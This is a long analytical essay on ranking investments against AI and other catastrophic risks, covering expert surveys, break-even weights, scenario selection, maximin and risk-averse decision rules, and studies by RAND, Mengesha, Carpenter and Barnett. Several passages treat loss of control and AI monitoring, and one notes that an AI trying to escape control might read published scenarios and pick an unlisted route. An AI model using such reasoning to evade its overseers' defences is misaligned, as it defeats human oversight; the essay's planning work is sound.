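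The survey's categories are another obstacle for the investment table. Saeri and colleagues put biological weapons and cyberattacks under one heading, with a single number for both, so a funder choosing between biological defences and cyber hardening cannot use the survey to compare the two threats.

### From a risk to an investment

The experts expected pragmatic mitigations to reduce the average severity of each of the 24 risks by between 0.36 and 0.53 points on the five-point scale. This suggests they think precautions in general would help, but the survey can't be used to rank particular measures. Saeri and colleagues suggest a separate study of how well those would work. RAND has run a Delphi exercise on AI policies.

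Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that a probability of catastrophe has no clear meaning without an assumption about what people will do to prevent it. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids by assuming that nobody will try to deflect one. AI has no such baseline, because companies work on making their systems controllable as part of making a useful product. Two experts who both say 10 percent may be assuming different amounts of future safety work, and would then disagree about how much good another grant would do.

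Even an agreed probability can hide that difference. Suppose three quarters of experts think it nearly impossible to build a powerful AI system that people can control, and the rest think it easy. They may disagree about a fact of engineering that no funder can change, or about who will build the system, a careful company with a large safety team or anyone with enough computers. The average of their probabilities would be the same in both cases, but in the second, a policy that restricts the technology to careful companies could remove much of the risk.

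So far, expert probabilities give weak support for any particular level of risk, somewhat better support for a rough ranking of threats, and almost none for estimates of how much a particular investment would change the risk. Improving each of these would take different research. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030, when the institute will be able to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about extinction. A large set of questions about rare events could show sooner whether forecasters tend to exaggerate small risks. To improve the ranking, the same people would have to rate every threat, with biological attacks and cyberattacks listed separately.

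The effect of an investment is the easiest of the three to test, at least in part. Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasting AI milestones because people can build a track record on them. A funder could likewise ask experts to predict, before a trial, how many dangerous DNA orders a screening system will catch or how often a monitoring tool will detect an AI system that disobeys instructions. Within months, the funder would learn which experts can judge how well a defence works, and could use their estimates for the payoffs in the table while still treating their probabilities of catastrophe as guesses.

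## How the choice of scenarios and weights changes the ranking

If expert probabilities of catastrophe are little better than guesses, a funder may prefer a method that doesn't use them. According to *How to think about an uncertain future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, specialists in deep uncertainty tend to see predicting probabilities as an unnecessary step that adds complexity and does little to improve the decision. Sceptics answer that these specialists still use weights, but hide them in the list of scenarios or in the way they count results. The investment table can help settle this, because anyone can change the scenarios or the weights and see whether the ranking changes.

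### The weight at which two investments tie

A funder who does use weights may need less than a full set of them. For any two investments a and d, with a weight p_s on each scenario, the gap between their average payoffs is

Σ_s p_s × [w(a, s) − w(d, s)]

The break-even weight on a scenario is the one that makes this sum zero. Biological defences avert 90 points more than the loss-of-control safeguards in a biological attack, the same amount in a cyberattack and 100 points less in a loss of control. Suppose the funder gives the cyberattack a weight of 0.2. If the biological attack gets a weight of b, the loss of control gets the remaining 0.8 − b, and the two investments tie when

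90b = 100 × (0.8 − b)

This gives b = 80/190, or about 0.42. Biological defences rank first if b is higher than that, and the safeguards rank first if it is lower. At the tie, both average 39.9 points, while cyber hardening and crisis response average less than 25. With the cyberattack weighted at 0.2, neither cyber hardening nor crisis response can rank first at any value of b.

The funder now only needs to ask experts whether they would put the weight on a biological attack above or below 0.42. Three experts who would have said 0.45, 0.6 and 0.75 would all answer "above", which favours biological defences, so the funder doesn't have to decide how to average their numbers. The funder could also ask whether a biological attack is more than about 1.1 times as likely as a loss of control, which would put the weight above 0.42. Some people who would refuse to give a probability for either might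 be willing to answer that.

Choosing the wrong investment matters little when the right weight is near the threshold of 0.42. If the right weight is 0.45, buying the safeguards averts 5.5 points less on average than buying biological defences would. If it is 0.6, the loss is 34 points. An expert who hesitates because the weight seems close to 0.42 therefore need not worry much about the answer, but an expert who thinks it could be 0.1 or 0.7 still has a serious problem that the simpler question doesn't solve.

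The break-even weight on the biological attack also depends on the cyberattack's weight and on the payoffs, which people may dispute. If the cyberattack gets a weight of 0.3, the break-even weight falls to 0.37. If the cyberattack's weight is more than about 0.39, cyber hardening beats both of the other investments at the point where they tie, and the funder has to compare a different pair. If the safeguards avert 60 points in a loss of control instead of 100, the break-even weight falls from 0.42 to 0.32. Using a break-even weight makes the question about probabilities easier, but somebody still has to estimate how well each defence works.

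### Counting a scenario twice

A funder who does not want to judge the weights may give every scenario the same one. With three scenarios, this puts the safeguards first. Suppose a planner then splits the biological attack into two scenarios, one in which the attackers release the pathogen at an airport and one in which they release it at a railway station. Every investment averts as much harm in one as in the other. With four equal weights, biological defences average (90 + 90 + 10 + 0) / 4, or 47.5 points, and the safeguards average (0 + 0 + 10 + 100) / 4, or 27.5, so biological defences now rank above the safeguards. The planner could equally have split one of the other scenarios.

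| Investment | No split | B split in two | C split in two | L split in two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological defences | 33.3 | 47.5 | 27.5 | 25 |
| Cyber hardening | 30 | 25 | 37.5 | 27.5 |
| Loss-of-control safeguards | 36.7 | 27.5 | 30 | 52.5 |
| General crisis response | 25 | 26.3 | 26.3 | 22.5 |

Whoever writes the list can therefore make any of the three specialised defences rank first without mentioning a probability. A Bayesian would avoid the problem by dividing the old weight on the biological attack between its two versions. But this works only if the old weight came from something better than counting scenarios, so the Bayesian must already have judged how likely the attack is.

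Duplicating a scenario does not change the ranking under maximin or minimax regret, because a repeated column contains no new worst payoff and no new regret. This is an advantage over equal weights. In practice, however, planners split a scenario because its versions differ, and this can change the minimax regret choice. Suppose that one pathogen is familiar and the other is new, so that biological defences avert 110 points against the first and 70 against the second, and all other payoffs stay the same. The average is still 90, but the largest regret for cyber hardening rises from 80 to 100, while that for crisis response stays at 85. The minimax regret choice therefore switches from cyber hardening to crisis response.

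The maximin choice can change too. If crisis response averts 51 points against one pathogen and 9 against the other, its average against the two is still 30, but its worst payoff falls from 15 to 9. Cyber hardening, which never averts less than 10, then becomes the maximin choice. In both cases the planner has described the same threat in more detail, and someone who splits the threat's original weight equally between the two versions would get the same averages as before.

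### Equal weights or no weights

*Model-based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, a guide to simulation for policy researchers based on a 2022 talk, started a long argument on the Effective Altruism Forum about whether to calculate expected values when the probabilities are unknown. One reader saw no reason not to, because if there are n possible outcomes and no reason to favour any of them, each can have a probability of 1/n. The reader argued that writing a question mark instead makes an otherwise sound model useless.

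Another commenter replied that a probability of 1/n for each outcome is appropriate only when the evidence for each is symmetrical or happens to balance exactly. More often, people have reasons on both sides and no good way to weigh them. Suppose someone considers the testimony in a dispute and settles on 50-50, then finds they missed a witness on one side. If 50-50 was right before, it must now be slightly wrong, but most people would find it as reasonable as before. This suggests that the number was never a precise statement of what they believed. The commenter preferred to give a range of probabilities and to support projects whose value depends less on arbitrary numbers, even if their estimated value is lower.

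The defender of 1/n replied with the example of a weighted coin. If nobody knows which side the weight favours, one could say that the chance of heads is somewhere between 1 and 99 percent, but one would bet on a single flip as if it were 50 percent. The defender agreed that such an estimate could easily change and that an audience might mistake it for a finding. But the defender saw these as reasons to do more research and label estimates more clearly, while still using the best estimate available today.

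This is persuasive for a single flip but less so for several. A fair coin lands heads five times in a row about 3 percent of the time. A coin that lands on one side 99 percent of the time, and is equally likely to favour heads or tails, lands heads five times in a row about 48 percent of the time. A funder who buys the same defence every year for five years is more like someone flipping the second coin. Bayesians can handle this by weighting each possible coin, but they then need more than a single probability of 50 percent.

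Another problem raised in the thread was what to count. Population growth, for instance, can take any value within a range, so nobody can say what n is. The defender replied that tiny differences between values rarely matter to a decision. That answers the worry about how finely to divide the scale, but the choice of scale can matter a great deal. Suppose a vaccine will take between one and four years to develop. If every duration is equally likely, the chance of having it within two years is one third. If every speed is equally likely, from a quarter of the work per year to all of it, the chance doubles to two thirds. A planner who treats speeds as equally likely therefore has more reason to rely on the vaccine than one who treats durations that way.

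The two sides may disagree less in practice than in theory. A later comment on *model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty* explained that researchers using these methods usually sample each uncertain factor evenly across its range, to avoid missing a region where a policy fails. The defender of 1/n said this was more or less the original suggestion.

The resemblance depends on how the analysts use the runs. If they sample evenly only to search for the conditions under which a plan fails, the specialists are right, because sampling one region more densely would usually lead to similar conditions. But the sceptics are right about ranking plans by the number of runs in which each one fails, because someone could change the ranking by widening the range for one factor, without learning anything new.

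The defender's own example shows that a funder may not need to assume equal weights. An action could lead to an outcome worth 1,000 points, one worth 500 or one worth −500, while doing nothing is worth 0. With equal weights, the action averages 333 points, so the defender would take it. A break-even calculation supports the same choice with a weaker assumption. Because the smaller gain equals the loss, doing nothing has the higher expected value only if the bad outcome is more likely than not. Someone who doubts that the outcomes are equally likely may still be confident that the bad one has a probability below one half. Maximin would favor doing nothing even if the bad outcome were very unlikely, and another participant pointed out that someone very averse to risk might make the same choice.

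One commenter proposed an even weaker claim, that funders should reject only sets of projects that are dominated whatever the probabilities. They conceded that this might rule out nothing, since even research could end up being misused. Others would keep any outcome that a well-validated model can produce, however unlikely, or let the people affected help choose the scenarios. Using a model this way makes sense for floods, but there is no validated model of loss of control, so people would have to choose those scenarios by judgement.

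### What a split budget implies

Maximin also implies a set of weights when the funder can divide the budget. If payoffs are proportional to money, the maximin split is the 31-45-24 division between biological defences, cyber hardening and the safeguards, which averts 32.6 points in every scenario. The implied weights are about 0.32 on the biological attack, 0.39 on the cyberattack and 0.29 on the loss of control. At these weights, each of the three investments averages 32.6 points and crisis response averages 25.7. No split of the budget can therefore average more than 32.6 points, so none can avert more than that in every scenario.

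Crisis response alone is never the best purchase. The split beats it in every scenario, so under any weights at least one of the three investments in the split must have a higher average than crisis response.

A maximin funder therefore buys what a Bayesian with those particular weights would also be content to buy. The weights come from the payoffs, not from evidence about attackers, so the purchase doesn't imply that the funder thinks a cyberattack is the most likely threat. The cyberattack gets the most weight because the available defences work worst against it. An opponent who wanted to limit the harm averted would choose among the three attacks in those proportions.

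If engineers improve the safeguards so that they avert 200 points in a loss of control instead of 100, the maximin split gives the safeguards about 13 percent of the budget instead of 24, because a smaller sum now buys the same protection. The implied weight on a loss of control falls from 0.29 to 0.16, although there is no new evidence about how likely it is. A Bayesian with fixed weights would find the improved safeguards more attractive than before. Maximin avoids subjective probabilities here, but it makes the weight on each threat depend on the quality of the defences. This is reasonable against an enemy who looks for gaps, but hard to justify for an accident.

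In the calculations so far, every dollar spent on a defence buys as much as the one before. With diminishing returns, later dollars buy less. Suppose that each payoff grows with the square root of the investment's share of the budget, so that a quarter of the money buys half the full payoff, and that the payoffs of different investments add up. The best share for each investment is then proportional to the square of its average payoff. The next table keeps the weight on the cyberattack at 0.2.

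| Weight on B | Biological defences | Cyber hardening | Loss-of-control safeguards | General crisis response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 25% | 13% | 49% | 12% |
| 0.42 | 36% | 13% | 37% | 14% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 12% | 23% | 15% |

With proportional returns, moving from the first row to the last would shift the whole budget from the safeguards to biological defences. With diminishing returns, the same move raises the share for biological defences from a quarter to a half. Crisis response, which could never rank first with proportional returns, now gets between 12 and 15 percent, because the first money spent on it does more good than the last money spent on the leading defence.

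Mistakes about the weights also matter less when returns diminish. Suppose the right weights are those in the last row, but the funder plans with equal weights. With proportional returns, the funder buys the safeguards and averts 32 points on average instead of 47. With diminishing returns, the funder spreads the money and averts 64.5 points instead of 66.4. So a funder who can divide the budget and expects returns to fall steeply has less reason to argue about exact weights and more reason to find out how quickly returns fall.

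Some projects instead do little until they reach a certain size. If payoffs grew with the square of a project's share of the budget, the 31-45-24 split would avert fewer than 14 points in every scenario, while giving crisis response the whole budget would avert at least 15.

### Which scenarios get on the list

In real planning, a set of scenarios can favour one threat even if nobody deliberately splits a scenario. Mengesha and colleagues point out that 12 of the 15 national planning scenarios that the United States drew up in the mid-2000s were about terrorism. Counting each scenario once gives terrorism 80 percent of the weight, however likely the planners thought it was. Officials used those scenarios to derive a list of capabilities for the whole country, so that list also leaned towards terrorism. The same scenarios continued to shape the list long after the threats had changed.

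Planners can also give a threat no weight by leaving it out. The United Kingdom's National Security Risk Assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years away and risks that assessors think are less likely than once in 100,000 years. Mengesha and colleagues note that some forecasts put advanced AI risks well above that likelihood. A two-year limit may suit a department preparing for next winter, but vaccine capacity or research on AI control can take longer to produce benefits.

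Climate research has a similar difficulty. Workman et al. (2021) observe that the scenarios which keep warming below 2°C overwhelmingly depend on large-scale removal of carbon dioxide from the air. They see this as one consequence of models that fail to account for deep uncertainty and differences in people's values. A planner who counted these scenarios might conclude that carbon removal is a robust investment, even though the count partly reflects how modellers set up their models.

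Mengesha and colleagues try to make such biases visible by deciding how the scenarios should differ before choosing them. Their four classes of threat are loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each class they choose three questions with two possible answers each, then look for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. For biological attacks, they ask whether somebody intends the harm, whether the actor is authorised to use the AI system for that purpose, and whether access to the capability is concentrated or widespread. A planner who had thought only of terrorists would then also have to consider accidents in authorised laboratories.

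This procedure is better than collecting whatever scenarios come to mind, but the number of scenarios in each class can still affect the ranking. With eight scenarios in each of four classes, biological attacks make up a quarter of the list. Adding a fourth question to that class alone would double its scenarios to 16 and raise its share to 40 percent. The procedure also favours severe cases, because the researchers choose the more severe scenario when more than one fits the same combination. Mengesha and colleagues accept that another team would draw up a different set. Without explicit weights, they write, "library composition becomes the implicit weighting", while explicit weights bring back the predictions they wanted to avoid. They claim that readers can at least see and dispute the choices.

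In his post on scenario planning, Corin Katzke discusses how to choose the dimensions of a scenario, which he calls strategic parameters. Examples are how soon transformative AI arrives and how hard it is to make such systems safe. In his view no single set is correct, because the right one depends on who is planning and for what. One planner may be able to change a parameter that another must take as given. For example, international safety standards are part of the scenario for a small charity, but a large government might treat them as one of its investments.

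Adding parameters makes a list of scenarios fairer but harder to use. Hua and Belfield studied how well EU competition law would work under different kinds of AI development. Their five parameters had 486 possible combinations, but they judged most of the parameters one at a time. Katzke warns that this can hide the effects of combinations. Taken separately, a slower arrival of powerful AI looks better than a faster one, and easy safety problems look better than hard ones. But if the safety problems turned out to be easy, people might prefer the benefits of AI to arrive sooner. Similarly, the loss-of-control safeguards might only help when AI arrives late and the safety problems are hard. A funder who judged them separately by arrival time and by difficulty could miss this.

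Kilian and colleagues used 14 parameters, giving more than 15 million combinations. They surveyed experts about each parameter and used a computer to reduce the combinations to four scenarios that matched clusters of the answers. Katzke objects that these scenarios can predict the future only as well as the experts can. A reader replied that the scenarios could be more reliable than the forecasts behind them, because experts might disagree about the current situation and still agree about how one development leads to another. Katzke granted this in principle, but noted that experts would have to agree on 91 pairwise relationships among the 14 parameters. The method therefore relies on forecasts to narrow its list of scenarios, although it began as an alternative to forecasting.

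### Threats that nobody has imagined

Choosing among known scenarios does not help with a threat that nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to find more of these threats and estimate their size. It divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those known to "God alone". The aim is to imagine catastrophes in the last group before they happen.

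Carpenter and colleagues take their model from terrorism insurance. In one exercise, the US government asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta on a weekday morning. It specified the amount of explosive and the direction of the wind. No such attack had happened, but these details allowed insurers to calculate the losses. Carpenter and colleagues would have an agency write stories about AI catastrophes in similar detail and pass them to a separate group of underwriters, people whose job is to price risks. The underwriters would estimate how often each event should occur and how much damage it would do. The agency would add these estimates to those for observed events, publish the results and write the next story.

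For each type of event, the expected yearly loss is its rate λ multiplied by its average damage ξ. An analyst who doesn't speculate notices only a fraction π of this loss and so misses

(1 − π) × λ × ξ

If an imagined attack would happen once in 1,000 years on average and cost $500 billion, its expected loss is $500 million a year. An analyst who counts only a fifth of that loss leaves out $400 million a year. The formula measures the gap between two estimates but does not show that the larger one is closer to the truth. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that estimates of an event that has not happened cannot be checked against reality. Their basic model assumes that the underwriters' errors about damage average out to zero, which is the assumption a critic of AI forecasts would reject.

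Frightening stories may produce exaggerated estimates. Separating the writers from the underwriters is meant to prevent this, because the underwriters can give a dramatic story a very low rate. The separation helps only if the underwriters become more sceptical as the stories become more extreme. If both groups share the same fears, an inflated figure could lead a regulator to ban or delay a technology. Added detail can also lead to exaggerated estimates, because each detail makes a story less likely to come true even when it makes the story more convincing.

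Scenario writers may prefer threats that resemble past ones or that they understand. Carpenter and colleagues suggest diverse teams and audits, and argue that even biased speculation improves the assessment of risk if it produces new scenarios. It may improve the estimate of total risk, but it can also make the ranking of threats less accurate. Suppose that biological attacks and loss of control each carry a true expected loss of 100, and that the scenarios imagined so far account for 30 of each. Analysts then correctly rank the two threats as equal. If the writers work only on biological attacks and raise that figure to 80, the estimated total rises from 60 to 110, which is closer to the true 200. But biological attacks now appear almost three times as serious as loss of control, and a funder with a fixed budget may make a worse choice than before.

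Carpenter and colleagues recommend working on several categories of risk in parallel, which would reduce this distortion but not remove it, because some categories are easier to write about than others. They also mention a difficulty peculiar to AI, which is that a system trying to escape control might read the published scenarios and choose something not among them. They therefore suggest keeping some scenarios secret. Secrecy would protect the defences, but outsiders could not then check whether the scenarios favour one threat over another.

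## What comparisons of AI policies have found

The payoffs in the investment table are invented, and a different decision rule, scenario list or set of weights can change its ranking. Real AI policies might be easier to rank if the same few did well by every standard. Only a handful of researchers have looked into this. Some asked people to rate policies, so their results show what the raters believe each policy would do. Others built models to calculate the effects, and their results follow from the modeller's assumptions. Nobody has yet been able to measure how much catastrophic harm an AI policy averted.

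### Thirteen government capabilities

Mengesha and colleagues carried out the most direct test in their 2026 pilot. They rated government capabilities against the scenarios they had collected for their four classes of AI threat. They listed 65 capabilities, each combining a function with a target, such as cutting off the deployment of an AI system.

For each capability in each scenario, the raters first answered three yes-or-no questions, which the team calls gates. Does the scenario create a need for the capability? Could a competent government deploy it in time without specific preparation? Is it necessary, meaning that it has no realistic substitute?

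They then used one three-point scale for effectiveness and another for externalities. Effectiveness runs from negligible, where the outcome is about the same as if the government had done nothing, to major, where the capability changes the course of the crisis. Externalities run from ordinary spending and effort to severe harm, which lasts for years or falls on people who faced little of the original risk. Each scenario is also classed by severity as national, globally catastrophic or existential.

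A capability's rating depends on when the government uses it. The raters looked for the earliest moment when the need existed, a well-meaning government would know about it and agree to act, and the action could still reach its target. They assumed that any earlier capability the rated one relied on was missing, and that any later one was in place.

Mengesha and colleagues then applied five decision rules to the ratings.

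| Decision rule | When a capability counts in a scenario |
|---|---|
| No-regret | It meets a need, is at least partly effective and has no severe side effects |
| Decisive-only | It has a major effect and no severe side effects |
| Do-no-harm | It is at least partly effective and has only ordinary costs |
| Load-bearing | It is at least partly effective and has no substitute |
| Worst-case | It passes the load-bearing rule in an existential scenario |

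A capability's score is the share of scenarios in which it counts, with all scenarios weighted equally. The ranking hardly changed under most rules, with institutional mobilisation and joint action with other countries at or near the top. But under the decisive-only rule, institutional mobilisation fell to 0.04 and containing deployment rose to 0.32, the highest score. Those two scores correspond to one and nine scenarios out of the 28 that Mengesha and colleagues give for the full matrix.

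Mengesha and colleagues conclude that if the ranking stays this stable when more experts rate more capabilities, a government could start preparing before its members agree on how much risk to accept.

### How much the agreement proves

Some of the agreement comes from the way the team defined the rules. Four of the five count a capability as soon as it is partly effective. These four treat side effects, substitutes and severity differently, but they all give a partial effect as much credit as a major one. Only the decisive-only rule requires a major effect, and it is the rule that changes the order. In the investment table, the result for general crisis response also depends on how large an effect is required, since it passes in all three scenarios at a standard of 15 points and in none at 40.

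The pilot also leaves out most of the rules that people disagree about, including those that compare average payoffs, worst payoffs or regrets. Mengesha and colleagues call the load-bearing rule "minimax", but it depends on whether a capability has a substitute, while Wald's minimax rule compares the worst outcome of each option.

A three-point scale could not settle those comparisons anyway, because the labels "partial" and "major" do not specify how much harm a policy averts. Suppose that coordination averts 10 points of harm in each of 24 scenarios, and containment averts 40 points in each of nine. Coordination then averts 240 points in total and containment averts 360. If all scenarios are weighted equally, containment has the higher average when it averts more than about 2.7 times as much harm as coordination in each scenario where it works.

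None of the five rules uses the answer to the second gate, although it matters a great deal to a funder, because paying for a capability in advance may add little if a government can improvise it during a crisis. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62 percent for loss of control and 57 percent for concentration of power, but 38 percent for biological attacks and 36 percent for cyberattacks. On these ratings, advance spending is most needed for the first two threats, regardless of how the capabilities are ranked.

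A ranking can also mislead when capabilities work only in combination. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 rated capabilities, and Mengesha and colleagues warn that a single gap could make the whole response fail. If detection and containment avert 100 points of harm together but nothing alone, a funder who buys only the higher-ranked one wastes the money. Few capabilities were indispensable in the biological scenarios, so a government could build those defences one at a time.

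The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and used no outside panel. It also reports different numbers of scenarios. Eight in each of four classes would make 32, but the full matrix has 28 and a comparison with British government scenarios has 29. The worst-case rule rests on only the seven scenarios that count as existential. One definition of the rule also includes globally catastrophic scenarios, which could change its results.

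The lead author had already argued for the kind of investment that came out well. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) says that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on prevention and neglect the ability to coordinate when prevention fails. Mengesha's four co-authors did the rating for the pilot, which offers some protection against bias, but ratings by people outside the team would be more convincing.

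Two of the pilot's recommendations need less evidence because they cost so little. Governments could decide in advance which institution would lead in each type of crisis, and they could check whether they have working contacts with AI laboratories, suppliers and foreign regulators. Either step could be worthwhile even if coordination actually ranked in the middle. The pilot gives much weaker support for moving a large sum from containment to coordination.

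### Investments that RAND's researchers call robust

RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends similar investments. It advises governments to build technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems and track AI progress, and forums for international coordination. It advises AI laboratories to invest in safety research and evaluation, and research funders to support better forecasting methods and better measures of what AI can do.

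They consider these investments useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through a technology unlike today's, because an institution able to evaluate AI systems does not depend on one technical design. By contrast, they think strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if powerful AI is close, and that waiting to see how AI affects jobs makes sense only if powerful AI is further off.

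The researchers argue for their list of investments without ratings or calculations. Because they did not score the investments in each scenario, a reader cannot tell how much worse evaluation would have to perform before another use of the money became the better choice. The researchers also disclose that language models did most of the drafting, while people directed, checked and revised the text.

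The researchers acknowledge that many of the recommended preparations might not be ready if human-level AI arrives between 2026 and 2029, as some leaders of AI laboratories expect. So the investments are robust across different arrival dates only if there is enough time to build them. A government that takes the earliest dates seriously might prefer a less durable measure that it can put in place within months.

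The pilot and the RAND recommendations both favour broad institutional capacity, but they are not independent evidence for it. Both draw on the literature on deep uncertainty and select for investments that help in many futures. General institutions tend to do well by that standard, as general crisis response does in the investment table. Their agreement is weaker evidence that such institutions would avert more harm than a specialised defence at the same price.

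### Desirable policies and feasible ones

While Saeri and colleagues asked their 272 experts about risks, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a panel's views on remedies. In a three-round Delphi study for RAND in January and February 2025, 24 US-based experts in AI technology and policy considered 11 categories of legal and policy measures that might give AI developers a reason to reduce the chance of catastrophe.

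The experts were not very optimistic about any of the policies. They were unsure whether most categories were desirable or feasible, and by the end they were more doubtful that most were feasible. They considered incentives to find and disclose risks and voluntary safety standards the two most promising. Mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards, and government restrictions on who may develop or use AI were among those they considered least promising. They thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years.

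A more effective policy can rank below a less effective one if it is less likely to be adopted. Suppose mandatory audits would avert 100 points of harm but have a 5 percent chance of becoming law, while voluntary standards would avert 10 points and have a 60 percent chance of adoption. On average, the standards would avert 6 points and the audits 5. A legislature that can pass the audit law should instead compare 100 points with 10, because it decides whether the audits become law.

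A charity that pays for advocacy also needs to know how much its money would change the chance of adoption. Suppose a grant could either raise the chance of an audit law from 5 to 7 percent, averting 2 points on average, or raise the chance of voluntary standards from 60 to 65 percent, averting half a point. The grant would be better spent on the audit law, even though that policy is less feasible. The RAND panel's judgements are helpful for deciding what might happen soon, but they do not measure how much a grant would change the chance of adoption.

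Judgements about feasibility can also become outdated faster than judgements about effects. The panel met in early 2025. Mengesha and colleagues note that a California law requiring developers to report serious incidents has applied since January 2026, and that a similar New York law will apply from January 2027. Romanosky and colleagues suggested that progress might come from the states, and from voluntary measures by industry and other groups, but these laws show that states can impose duties while federal legislation remains unlikely.

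### When attitudes to risk reverse the order

A 2023 comparison of seven charitable projects did use the size of each payoff, and its rankings changed much more than the pilot's. The projects were malaria prevention, road safety laws, a campaign against battery cages for hens, two ways to improve the lives of farmed shrimp, and two efforts to reduce existential risk. Of the last two, one was more speculative, with a higher expected value but a greater chance of doing nothing or making matters worse.

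The researcher began with a choice between a 99 percent chance of saving 10 people and a 1 percent chance of saving 1,200. The second option saves 12 people on average and the first saves 9.9, yet many would take the first. A funder who dislikes risk might worry that the world will end up in a terrible state, or that the funder's own money will achieve nothing or do harm. These two worries can lead to opposite choices.

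The philosopher Lara Buchak devised a rule that can express both. It starts with the worst payoff, x₁, and adds each possible improvement up to the best, xₙ, after adjusting the chance of getting it:

x₁ + r(P₂) × (x₂ − x₁) + … + r(Pₙ) × (xₙ − xₙ₋₁)

Here Pᵢ is the chance of getting at least xᵢ, and the function r represents the attitude to risk. If r leaves every chance unchanged, the result is ordinary expected value. If r squares each chance, a one-in-three chance of an improvement is weighted as one in nine, so the worst payoff has more influence.

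The next table applies this squared version to the investment example, assuming each threat is equally likely. The last two columns use the earlier invented figures for harm without defences, which were 100 points for a biological attack, 80 for a cyberattack and 1,000 for a loss of control.

| Investment | Average harm averted | Risk-weighted harm averted | Average harm remaining | Risk-weighted harm remaining |
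|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological defences | 33.3 | 13.3 | 360.0 | 580.0 |
| Cyber hardening | 30.0 | 18.9 | 363.3 | 576.7 |
| Loss-of-control safeguards | 36.7 | 14.4 | 356.7 | 541.1 |
| General crisis response | 25.0 | 21.7 | 368.3 | 576.1 |

Funders who fear achieving nothing judge investments by the harm averted, which leads them to switch from the safeguards to crisis response. If they instead fear the worst state of the world, they judge by the harm remaining and keep the safeguards, whose lead over the next best investment grows from 3.3 points to 35.

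The existential projects in the charity comparison followed the same pattern. Assuming that preventing a catastrophe brings benefits for 10,000 to 100,000 years, these projects were between five and about a hundred times as cost-effective as the next best projects on expected value. They kept that advantage under a rule that gave extra weight to the worst states of the world. But when the researcher applied risk aversion to the difference the money made, even a slight degree made the speculative project worse than doing nothing. The safer project was still better than doing nothing under slight aversion, but not under moderate aversion.

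On expected value, someone should prefer a chance of saving 1,000 people to saving 10 for certain whenever the chance exceeds 1 percent. On one version of the rule, someone with a moderate aversion, who insists on a chance of at least 3 percent, would fund neither existential project.

Aversion to ambiguity also hurt the speculative project. The researcher modeled this aversion by taking many estimates of how much a project changes the risk and giving extra weight to the worst ones. At high levels of aversion, the speculative project again became worse than doing nothing, but a project with a high chance of having some effect and a low chance of backfiring could still do well.

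The hen campaign averted more than ten times as much suffering per dollar as the malaria charity under almost every rule and level of aversion. The road safety project had about a 24 percent chance of success and roughly the same expected value as the malaria charity, but low to moderate aversion to making no difference cut its relative value by at least half.

These results depend on many guesses, including how much hens and shrimp can suffer and how long the benefits of preventing a catastrophe last. When the researcher assumed that those benefits last only 100 to 1,000 years, the expected value of the existential-risk projects fell to about that of the hen campaign. The calculation also left out diminishing returns. It is therefore better evidence about how the decision rules work than about which charity to support. It did not compare defences against different AI threats.

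The charity comparison suggests a reason why the pilot's ranking was stable. Some of the charity projects differed in value by factors of a hundred or more, and several could do harm. Those differences affected the rules' results. The pilot's scale had only three levels of effectiveness, which compresses such differences and leaves less room for the rules to produce different rankings.

A public funder has little reason to reject a project for fear that it will achieve nothing. If 500 funders each pay for a different project with an independent 1 percent chance of preventing a catastrophe, there is more than a 99 percent chance that at least one project will succeed. If each funder refuses because its own project will probably fail, the public loses that protection. The fear of doing harm is easier to defend, particularly for AI projects that might accidentally speed up a dangerous technology.

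### Language models as writers and judges

Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, tested how the choice of policy changes with the weight given to each goal. They studied three harms from generative AI in the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. These harms are very different from the catastrophes in the investment table, but the method could apply to others.

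Members of the public had proposed actions for particular groups, such as that news publishers should be open about using AI in their stories. For political manipulation there were 31 actions, which can form just over two billion different packages. Barnett and colleagues scored a package with the formula

F = αM − βC + γD

M is the perceived reduction in harm, C is the cost and D is public support. The weights α, β and γ express how much each matters.

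To estimate M, the researchers began with three short stories about each harm, set in the United States about five years ahead. A language model rewrote each story as if the package were in force. A language model then rated the severity of the harm and the number of people affected in the original and rewritten stories. They weighted severity at 65 percent and the number affected at 35 percent.

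They themselves rated each action's cost from low to high, and could mark an action as legally or technically unworkable. They took public support from earlier surveys of how strongly people agreed with an action and how high a priority they gave it. A genetic algorithm then searched for good packages by combining parts of high-scoring ones, occasionally changing an action at random, and repeating the process. This can find good packages without testing them all, but it may miss the best one.

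| Goals with the most weight | Weights on harm, cost and support | Average number of actions | Average fall in severity on a five-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally | 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 1 | 1.28 |
| Harm only | 1, 0, 0 | 11 | 1.76 |
| Mostly harm | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 5 | 1.58 |
| Harm and cost | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 3 | 1.67 |
| Harm and support | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 7 | 1.73 |
| Mostly cost | 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 2 | 1.42 |
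| Mostly support | 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 2 | 1.19 |

The packages depended heavily on the weights. With equal weights, the algorithm usually chose a single action, partly because each extra action adds to the total cost. Barnett and colleagues averaged public support across the package, so adding a popular action may not raise that average. When they ignored cost, two thirds of the runs included at least one action that their own panel considered unworkable.

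Three actions reduced severity about 95 percent as much as eleven did, so larger packages brought little extra benefit. A few actions appeared in the final packages under many different weights. For political manipulation, 69 percent of the final packages required technology companies to be open about how they collect and use data. A policymaker could reasonably examine such an action first, since choosing it does not depend on one view of how to trade cost against support.

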